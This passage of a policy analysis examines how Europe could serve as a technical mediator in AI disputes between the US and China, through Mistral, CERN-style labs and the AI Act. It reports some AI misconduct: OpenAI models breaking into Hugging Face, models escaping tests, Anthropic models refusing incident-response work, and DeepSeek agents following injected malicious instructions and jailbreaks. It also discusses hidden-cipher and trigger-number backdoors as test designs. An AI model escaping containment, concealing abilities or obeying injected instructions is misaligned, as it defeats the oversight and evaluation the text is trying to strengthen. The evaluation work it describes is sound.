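The AI Office could test its embedded evaluation plans at Mistral before it asks an American company to accept them. Evaluators could find out how long they need to stay, which logs are useful and how to handle a dispute over blacked-out passages. A mistake at Mistral would annoy the French government but wouldn't carry the same risk of a trade dispute as a mistake at an American company. Evaluators might go easy on Mistral, though, because so many European politicians want it to succeed.

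### Something to restrain

Mistral also gives Washington and Beijing a reason to want Europe's signature. An agreement between them to stop publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking would be less effective if Mistral could go on publishing such weights from Paris.

But Europe would then be a party to the agreement, with a company to protect. Suppose the limit were a score on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and repair software flaws. According to Mistral, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 57%, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56%, and Mistral's own Large 4 51%. A limit of 55% would bind the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, but not Mistral, while a limit of 50% would bind all three. A European mediator might have good technical reasons to propose 55%, but Beijing would be unlikely to believe them.

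Europe would also have to make the concession before Mistral releases a model, because nobody can recall public weights. Large 4's weights are already public, so Europe can only offer restraint on future models. That offer is worth little today, since anyone who wants a more capable open model can get one from China, but it would become valuable if Mistral caught up.

### Mistral's safety record

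Mistral's most prominent safety claim is that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, on average across three public sets of test prompts. Mistral measured refusal rates of 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is a good result for Large 4, but it only measures how well the safeguards handle prompts that anyone can look up, not how much harm the model could help with if the safeguards failed.

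In *Le Chonk on the Scales*, Maier (2026) points out that refusal rates also don't capture how easily people can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model. Maier adds that Mistral saw some cyber misuse in live traffic and said it was adjusting its safeguards. Mistral deserves some credit for disclosing the misuse.

Mistral's best cyber result calls for similar caution. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The test therefore mostly measured what each company allows its model to do, and the result doesn't show that the French model has overtaken the American ones at this work.

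Mistral's launch announcements mainly describe what customers can do with Large 4 in coding, cyber defence, finance and law. A mediator in the bioweapon dispute would want results from biology tests run with the safeguards off and compared with human baselines. Mistral may have included such results in its Model Report, but the AI Office has to keep that report confidential.

Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, criticised Mistral for withholding the training data of its previous flagship, Large 3, and argued that without that data nobody can properly test the model's performance or its compliance with the law. This goes too far for dangerous capabilities, which testers routinely measure without seeing the training data. But testers need the data to find out whether a model has memorised the answers to a test, and a European company could choose to let European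 testers check.

### A commercial rival of both sides

Mistral has often argued for lighter rules. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, it wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, campaigned for a similar position. France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation of these models, but the final Act included binding duties. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. About a week later, Mistral said it would sign the Code of Practice.

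It is normal for a company to oppose a rule and then comply with it. Mistral also found the code tolerable enough to sign, which Meta did not. But officials who ask Mistral's engineers about a proposed limit on open weights should expect an answer that reflects the company's business model.

Mistral's sales pitch could cause more trouble for a mediator than its lobbying. Stock questioned whether companies can trust Chinese open models, suggesting that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. He also warned customers that they could lose access to closed American models. Both risks are real, but Mistral profits when customers worry about them. If European testers reported a hidden flaw in a Chinese model, its developer could point out that Europe's leading AI company had been warning customers about Chinese models for months.

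Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, although two Chinese models are ahead of it in Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index. Companies often exaggerate like this, but a mediator can't risk repeating such a claim. It would be safer to ask Mistral's staff how training works and to let people with no stake in the company compare models.

### Risks that appear only at the frontier

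The Expert Forum's report of July 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, concluded that non-frontier models are "an imperfect substitute" for frontier models, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The conclusion concerned access, because companies outside Europe develop most of the best models, but it also applies to testing for danger, to a degree that depends on the risk.

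For testing cyber attack capabilities, a model some months behind the frontier is a decent substitute for a frontier model. Mistral Large 4 solves 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a set drawn from security competitions, and in AISI's July tests other open-weight models were only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. European testers could learn a lot from such a model about simulated networks, scaffolds and containment.

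Scientific work is harder to study this way. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks for AI agents, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in October, while the best open-weight model scored 13%. Testers who had worked only with open-weight models would have seen them fail most of the tasks, and might have concluded that AI agents could not yet do such research. They would also have had little practice at judging whether a success was dangerous, which is what the governments in the bioweapon dispute need to know.

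A weaker model is still useful when the better ones are unavailable. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. In July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the platform's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A European institute that uses AI to grade answers or investigate an incident could run Mistral's Large 4 on its own computers, and would not have to explain to the US or China why it relied on the other's model.

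This independence has limits, because Mistral trains its models on American chips. The Expert Forum warned that the next one to two years could be decisive, and named computing infrastructure and the energy to power it as Europe's most urgent priorities for that period. The experts also saw leverage in Europe's market size, regulation and industry, but most of that leverage would exist without Mistral.

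### What EUROPA could add

Europe may soon have another large model. EUROPA, a consortium under Italy's Domyn, won the European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge in June 2026. According to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*, the consortium will build an open-source model of more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages.

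EUROPA's size alone would not put it at the frontier. Mistral's Large 3 already had 675 billion parameters in December 2025, and Large 4, with a trillion, scores less than half as high as the best American models. EUROPA is also unlikely to be ready before 2027. Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months, but on a cluster it already owned and with a team that had built several models together. By the time a consortium has gathered its data, trained the model and tested it, the leading models will have improved again.

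EUROPA could be more useful to researchers than to negotiators. If the consortium publishes the training data and copies of the model saved at different stages of training, as well as the final weights, testers could study when a dangerous skill appears and whether their tests detect it in time. American and Chinese scientists could repeat the work on the same files without asking a company for access. Even a model well behind the frontier would be good enough for much of this work.

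It would also test the EU's impartiality. If the model used all 400 billion parameters on each of 15 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the AI Act's threshold. The AI Office would then have to supervise a model that the Commission itself had picked as a winner, and OpenAI's lawyers would watch how strictly it did so.

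## Would a CERN-style research facility make Europe more credible?

A public laboratory might be a more natural place for American and Chinese scientists to study a dangerous model together than Mistral, which has investors to satisfy, or EUROPA, which the Commission expects to deliver a product. European researchers have been calling for a "CERN for AI" since 2018, according to *CERN for AI*, a page by CLAIRE, one of their networks. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched something a little like it in Paris.

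### What CERN is and which parts people want to copy

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva with an annual budget of about 1.3 billion Swiss francs. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, when Europe was losing its best physicists to the United States and no European country could match the superpowers alone. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens, who are both on the board of CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), attribute CERN's success to how the founders set it up. A treaty secures CERN's funding for decades, and all of it is public. Neither industry nor any single country controls the laboratory. Each member sends a scientist and a political delegate to the governing council. The equipment is in one place, and visiting researchers take what they learn home with them.

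CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, which made it easier for scientists from rival countries to work there. CERN began cooperating with Soviet physicists in the 1960s. But it ended its agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, so its openness depends on its members' foreign policy.

Most of the AI proposals adopt CERN's pooled funding, and many adopt its single site, but they are much more cautious about open membership and public results.

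### The proposals

The most expensive plan comes from CLAIRE and the robotics association euRobotics. They want about €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, according to euRobotics' *Moonshot proposal*. That is €16.7 billion a year, or 12 times CERN's annual budget. The plan's main aim is to keep Europe in the AI race, and it would include Britain and perhaps Canada, Japan and the United States. In March 2024 the Commission's scientific advisers proposed a different version, a "CERN for AI in Science", according to CEPS's *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

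The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), formerly the International Center for Future Generations, puts more weight on safety. Its first report, *CERN for AI*, makes trustworthy AI the laboratory's core mission and recommends several competing lines of research. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The follow-up, *Building CERN for AI*, proposes starting with the EU, its close neighbours in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later in a lower tier, which would protect sensitive technology.

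The European Commission has set up RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes as a virtual institute envisioned as a "CERN for AI". It pools researchers, computing, data and grants for basic AI research and for using AI in other sciences. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* reports that the pilot has €107 million and that a further €600 million from the EU's research fund pays for access to large computing centres. In June 2026 RAISE was still in its pilot phase and recruiting an academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

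Hoos and Irgens say that RAISE and the Commission's computing schemes are nothing like CERN. They have a point, since RAISE has no site or treaty. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *The RAISE trilemma* that RAISE could become "everything and nothing at once" without a clearer focus.

The Commission's Frontier AI Initiative, which dates from late 2025, isn't a laboratory either. So far it has mainly brought together other projects, such as the contest that EUROPA won and the Expert Forum. CFG wanted the initiative to pool resources with like-minded countries and develop reliable models at frontier scale. Germany's SPRIND is taking a rival approach by trying to build at least three European frontier laboratories.

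Seven countries launched the newest scheme, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in Paris. It will be a non-profit laboratory that combines public computing time with €800 million of private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The Élysée's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes it as a venture in "sovereign AI research". Because so much of its money is private, EFAI already departs from CERN's rule that only governments pay.

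In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a different kind of institution, a closed international laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be highly secure and the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a ban on everyone else. The proposal doesn't address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

| Scheme | Main purpose | Money | Members | Secrecy |
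|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Competing in AI | €100bn over six years, proposed | EU and associated countries; perhaps Canada, Japan, US | Not the main concern |
| CFG's CERN for AI | Trustworthy AI | €30–35bn over three years, proposed | EU and neighbours, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Tiered access |
| RAISE | Science with and about AI | €107m pilot | Existing European institutions | Mostly ordinary research |
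| Frontier AI Initiative | Competitiveness, sovereignty, security | Spread over several programmes | EU | Depends on the project |
| EFAI | Frontier research, less dependence | Over €1bn | Seven European countries | Not yet clear |
| MAGIC | Sole developer of advanced AI | No agreed budget | States that sign | Closed |

### How far the money goes

EFAI has the largest budget of the laboratories that have received pledges. Spread over five years, its €1 billion is €200 million a year, about 3% of the $7 billion or so that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. The gap has probably widened a lot since then. *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $4 billion to $100 billion in two years. OpenAI's computing bill may now exceed even the €16.7 billion a year that the moonshot asked for.

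In September 2026 a group of European experts advised against trying to close the gap. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) focuses instead on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. The group included the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager, a former vice-president of the Commission, and took no money from companies or governments. According to Nič, it estimated that a serious attempt to catch up would cost around €800 billion over three years, and thought a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst choice.

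That is about 25 times CFG's estimate for a "world-class AI developer" over the same length of time. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, and the cost of competing has risen since CFG's estimate. But anyone who wants a European laboratory at the frontier now has to explain why €35 billion would be enough.

The strategy proposes that a European country offer a developer land, a grid connection and quick permits for a data centre. In return, the developer would guarantee access to its models on the same terms its customers at home get, including limited releases like that of Claude Mythos Preview. A company that broke the contract could lose its cheap electricity or, in the extreme case, its chips. According to Nič, both American and Chinese companies are desperate for sites.

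Unlike a laboratory, this could give European testers a reliable way to get other people's newest models. ENISA's long wait for Mythos shows how useful that would be. The contract would also have to include versions without safeguards. The host government would become a business partner of the companies it might have to judge. The Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* doubts that Europe's bargaining power is as strong in practice as in theory, partly because its partners may worry about powerful technology spreading.

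medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026) describes a strategy to build public expertise by bringing top AI specialists and technology into European institutions. The EU's planned evaluation capacity would be a natural place for these specialists. A mediator would gain more from a few hundred of them with good access than from a second-rate frontier developer.

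### From a laboratory to a trusted finding

The case for a laboratory doesn't depend on Europe catching up, though. The Centre for Future Generations says in *CERN for AI* that its version would make Europe a global hub for AI safety. To help a mediator, the laboratory would have to discover things that other testers can't, keep the researchers who discovered them, and persuade Washington and Beijing to take the results seriously.

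The first part looks achievable, because a laboratory that trains its own models knows what went into them. Suppose it trained ten pairs of models, with the two in each pair identical except that one had been trained to use a secret cipher and hide that ability. The laboratory could send the pairs to testers in several countries without saying which model was which. A team that guessed would get all ten right only about once in 1,000 attempts, so a perfect score would be good evidence that a team's tests detect hidden abilities. Outsiders can't run this exercise on a commercial model because they don't know whether it has hidden abilities.

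This would not require a frontier budget. Mistral's two-month training run for Large 4 comes to about 5.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about €16 million at an assumed €3 per chip-hour. Twenty models of that size would cost around €330 million, a third of EFAI's initial funding. Starting from one shared model and varying only the last stage of training would be far cheaper. The results might not fully apply to the most capable models, which are better at detecting when they are being tested, but would still show which testing methods fail on easier cases.

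Keeping skilled people also seems realistic. Tübingen has attracted senior safety researchers with much less money. Visiting researchers at CERN return home afterwards, and a similar arrangement would suit the AI Office and the national institutes, which need people who have trained and tested models.

Getting American and Chinese scientists to work there together is the weakest step. None of the European proposals names China as a member. CFG would admit trusted partners first, the moonshot mentions the United States only as a possibility, and EFAI exists partly to reduce Europe's reliance on both countries. The US government, already reluctant to let outsiders test American companies' newest models, would probably worry that a shared laboratory would leak technology to China. If only Europeans and their allies worked there, the Chinese government would have little more reason to accept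 its findings than it has to accept AISI's.

The exercise with hidden ciphers could avoid part of this problem because participants wouldn't have to work in the same building. The laboratory could send the models to CAISI and the Chinese testing institutes, then publish the answers after both had replied. If both sides used a method that kept working, both would have reason to trust it before any dispute began. The laboratory would help with the ability to check claims and perhaps with acceptance, but it would still need someone else to provide access to country A's model in the bioweapon dispute, because it would have no right to test that model itself.

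### Objections

Critics of the analogy say CERN can publish everything because its discoveries can't be used as weapons. A laboratory that discovered how to make a model better at designing pathogens could not publish the method. CERN's founders had a milder version of this problem, since nuclear physics had recently produced the atomic bomb, and they dealt with it partly by choosing what to study. An AI laboratory could do the same and concentrate on whether tests detect hidden skills or whether models behave differently when a task looks like a test. It could publish most of that work, especially if it used harmless tasks, such as ciphers, in place of dangerous ones. This approach would work much less well in biology, where the best test questions are themselves dangerous.

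Open membership also conflicts with security. A laboratory holding frontier models would be an obvious target for spies, and CFG's tiers are a sensible defence. But a Chinese scientist who could enter only the outer tier would have to trust whatever happened in the inner one, and a mediator is supposed to remove the need for that kind of trust. CFG also wants its laboratory to build systems against cyber attacks, disinformation and terrorism, which would tie it to defence and police agencies. It would probably be better to keep any such work in a separate institution and leave the open laboratory with models that are not worth stealing.

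Another worry is that a public laboratory would speed up the race. Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* proposes that Europe instead pursue useful applications and leave the contest for the most powerful models. *The smart second mover*, which Saa-Requejo co-wrote, objects on economic grounds that a "sovereign" rival would be a costly mistake and is unlikely to succeed. Supporters can answer that their laboratory would have a safety mission, but several companies that are now racing had one too. A promise to train only models well behind the frontier would be more convincing. That limit would work for testing research but would defeat the purpose of the moonshot.

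Member states would certainly compete to host the facility. In 2017 EU ministers chose the new home of the European Medicines Agency by drawing lots between Amsterdam and Milan, and Germany's federal states have already competed for a much smaller AI institute. RAISE avoids this competition by having no site, but it therefore lacks the concentration that Hoos and Irgens consider essential. As a compromise, CFG proposes giving RAISE a central hub for basic research and a network of programmes elsewhere. A hub in Switzerland might look more neutral to Beijing but would be harder to run as an EU body.

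The legal form involves a similar choice. CFG prefers a joint undertaking, a kind of body that the EU can create without a new international treaty, because Article 187 of an existing one already allows it. Hoos and Irgens want a treaty like CERN's and independence from the Commission. Their version would take longer to negotiate but would suit a mediator better, because the Commission also regulates AI and may soon prosecute American developers.

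The last objection is that any laboratory would arrive too late. The EU's envoy for industrial AI says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). EFAI isn't due to open until about six months into that period. The Commission plans to develop RAISE further under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, according to its *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. CERN needed three years from its founding to start its first accelerator.

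That deadline is mainly about economic competition. Governments will still disagree about dangerous models in 2029, and a laboratory with two years of published results would then be more useful than a new one. The delay matters more for a dispute in 2027, which European testers would have to handle with the staff and access they already have. Before EFAI opens, its founders could at least decide whether American and Chinese scientists may visit. That would be harder to negotiate once the laboratory holds models and data its members want to protect.

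## Can EU law open a technical channel to Chinese developers?

A European mediator would have to understand Chinese models as well as American ones, and would benefit from contacts at Chinese companies who could answer technical questions. The AI Act gives the EU a right to ask such questions. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that a Chinese developer had answered any, and Europe was learning about Chinese models mostly by downloading them.

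### When the Act applies to a Chinese company

The Act applies to foreign companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if they charge nothing for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, therefore probably places a model on the EU market when it uploads the weights to a platform that Europeans use, even without an office in Europe. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases publicly.

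Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. Companies usually hire a specialist firm for this, so the Office gets a reliable contact, but not necessarily one with engineering expertise.

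Developers of open-weight models have fewer duties if the licence is free and open-source and they publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use. These developers need neither a representative nor most of the documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* requires this summary from every provider. For models already on the market when the rules began in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, it is not due until August 2027, according to the CADE Project's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*.

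This relief does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. The developer then needs a representative and full documentation, and must meet the extra duties for such models. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, warns Chinese companies that an open licence will not exempt them from these duties.

### Which Chinese models cross the threshold?

The usual formula for training compute needs one adjustment for Chinese models. Most of the large ones are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

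6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the 10²⁵ floating-point operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Two models from 2025 whose developers published enough figures to estimate their training compute are also below the threshold.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
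| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48% |

The newest models are much larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Outsiders don't know its active parameter count or training token count, so they can only calculate what values would put it over the threshold. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, it would cross the threshold with about 108 billion active parameters, or 3.6% of the total. With 30 trillion tokens, 1.9% would be enough. For comparison, K2 used 3.2% of its parameters for each token, Mistral Large 4 uses 4.9% and DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5%. K3 is therefore probably over the threshold, and requesting its active parameter and token counts would settle the matter.

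The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's benchmark results, autonomy and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Both routes to designation are hard to apply to Chinese open-weight models. Designation by capability depends on a comparison with the most advanced models, so a Chinese developer could contest it by citing American tests that put its model months behind. Reach, the other route, is hard to measure because people who download weights don't register with the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found the same problem in the United States, where companies widely use Chinese open-weight models but much of that use is hard to track.

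### Who has signed, and who has answered?

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, like other Chinese developers, have not signed the Code of Practice. Chinese model developers also have not signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which had about 190 signatories by August 2026. According to Huxiu, its only Chinese-funded signatory is the computer maker Lenovo. None of the three developers is publicly known to have appointed a representative under Article 54, although a developer could do so without announcing it.

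Training-data summaries are easier to check because they have to be public. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin looked for them in August 2026, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei. American companies did not do especially well either, since most of the summaries AIAL graded got a C for transparency.

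The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission contacted developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Several Chinese companies fit that description and very likely received a request, but the Commission has not named the recipients.

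A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one and then a fine. AIAL had found 39 summaries by 7 August, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 in a later, undated count, so the pressure may be working on some companies. Paperwork alone would still not amount to a technical channel. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the Office expected companies to have a representative and their documents ready, and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions.

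Conversation would be more useful to a mediator. The European Commission prefers to assess compliance through "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps formal powers for cases where talking is not enough, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The dialogues started a year before those powers took effect. If no Chinese developer takes part, the Office knows the safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI much better than their counterparts at DeepSeek.

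### What American testers found in Chinese models

CAISI has published the most detailed government tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents built on its most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

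CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and reported that it scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5, but only 40% on the Cybench security exercises, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that it was about eight months behind leading American models. Two of the nine were held-out tests, whose questions the model could not have seen in training.

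UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, examines cyber risk in more depth. In one of its two tests, ExploitBench, a model is given 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scored on how far it gets towards taking over the target. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

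The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. That one success shows that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network without help, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

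These results are useful, but a European mediator could not adopt them as they stand. President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the US commerce secretary presented the first report as a comparison of American and "adversary AI". The DeepSeek and K2 Thinking reports also measured how often the models repeat Communist Party talking points. Those measurements may matter to someone choosing a chatbot, but they have nothing to do with weapons and give Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss the other findings.

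Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the Joint Research Centre (JRC) is studying Chinese models alongside American and European ones on its own secure computers, without having asked the Chinese developers for special access. ENISA is also testing a couple of Chinese models. But an official said safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests, and neither body has published results that a mediator could use.

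### What Chinese developers disclose

The most developed Chinese risk framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets "red lines", which mark intolerable risks, and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings. Developers can release models below the yellow line, in the green zone, with routine precautions. In the yellow zone, between the two lines, they need stronger safeguards and approval. Above the red line, they should suspend development or deployment.

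The two organisations then used the framework to test recent Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, self-replication and deception. They found that no model crossed a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuading people, and they could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

The framework overlaps heavily with the EU code. Both rely on capability thresholds set in advance and cover much the same risks. European and Chinese testers could usefully discuss where the yellow line for biology should be, without invoking the AI Act. But the framework does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, so it is better evidence of what Chinese researchers think than of what Chinese companies do.

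Moonshot says it deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyber attacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The Next Web reported in October that removing cyberattack material from the training data had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The older K3, which CAISI and AISI had examined three months earlier, had scored 33%. Moonshot deserves credit for the precaution, but the model it released was still far better at hacking than K3.

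### What the law could add

Anyone with enough computing power can check the 81% figure, but checking how Moonshot achieved it requires the company's training records, which the AI Office, unlike someone who downloads the model, could request. Those records might also help test the House committee's claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Europe might prefer not to investigate that claim, since any finding would draw it into a trade dispute between the two governments it hoped to mediate between.

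Incident reports would probably be more valuable. Outsiders learned from OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies' models had escaped from tests. If a Chinese model did the same in a Hangzhou laboratory, no test of the published weights would reveal it. Chinese developers whose models pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, although the dispute over the research exemption applies to them as much as to OpenAI.

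The law might also give Europe earlier information. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. The advance notification that the AI Act requires could come months earlier, but a developer that has not published a summary of its last model is unlikely to give advance notice of its next one.

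Public weights are especially useful to a mediator because a European team that tests them can show its work to Washington and Beijing, and both can repeat the tests on identical files. Once the team has downloaded the weights, the developer also cannot withdraw access partway through. By contrast, the AI Office must keep most of what it learns from a company confidential.

Neither approach reliably finds the kind of hidden behaviour that worries the House committee, which warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If a model had been trained to write insecure code only when a prompt contained one particular eight-digit number, a tester who tried a million different numbers would have a 1% chance of finding it. Training records might reveal the behaviour if an employee or a poisoned dataset had introduced it without the company's knowledge, but a company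 that did it on purpose would be unlikely to document it for the EU.

The balance between the two approaches could change. China is considering restrictions on exporting its most advanced models, and Huxiu quotes the American academic Ethan Mollick as saying that the era of open-weight frontier models may not last long. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights but still sold access in Europe, legal requests would become much more important.

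### Could enforcement close the channel?

European regulators have already tried to use data protection law to compel DeepSeek. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer wholly insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores. Berlin's data protection commissioner also asked DeepSeek to comply and, when it did not, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025.

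These cases suggest that a Chinese developer may prefer losing some European users to answering a regulator. They also show that such an order achieves little against an open-weight model, because Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights or use them through another company's service. Italy's competition authority, however, pursued a narrower complaint that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about false answers, and closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings. DeepSeek was apparently willing to deal with a European authority when the demand was specific and easy to meet.

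If a developer did leave, the Act could still apply to its models. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes responsible for it. Siemens is integrating Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, according to Huxiu. If Alibaba withdrew them from Europe, Siemens might take on duties it could not fulfil, because it has no records of how Alibaba trained them. The EU would have a cooperative company to question, but Siemens would know much less about the models than Alibaba does.

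Beijing may also forbid a willing company to answer. China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. In 2024 Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, cited Chinese law in contesting the European Commission's demand for emails stored in China, which the Commission wanted for a subsidy investigation. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand. China's commerce ministry later declared such investigations a trade barrier. A request for Moonshot's training records could lead to a similar dispute over much more sensitive material.

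So far China has not treated the AI Act as an attack. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) described the new rules neutrally. The Commission has publicly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, but no Chinese companies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so Beijing has had little to object to. This may avoid offending China, but it supports the American complaint that EU rules fall mostly on American companies. If the Commission sent Moonshot the same safety questions as OpenAI and said so publicly, it would look fairer to Washington but risk a refusal from Beijing.

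The JRC could start less confrontationally by sending each developer the draft test results for its models and asking for corrections before publication, as careful testers often do. Moonshot's engineers would have a reason to reply, because a mistake would hurt their product. They could do so without accepting that European law binds them or handing over anything that Chinese law protects. Huxiu suggests that Beijing, too, has an interest in keeping the European market open, as a counterweight to American control over access to models. That interest is probably a better basis for technical contact than the threat of a 3% fine, at least with companies that earn little in Europe.

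## Do scientific assessment reports give Europe authority?

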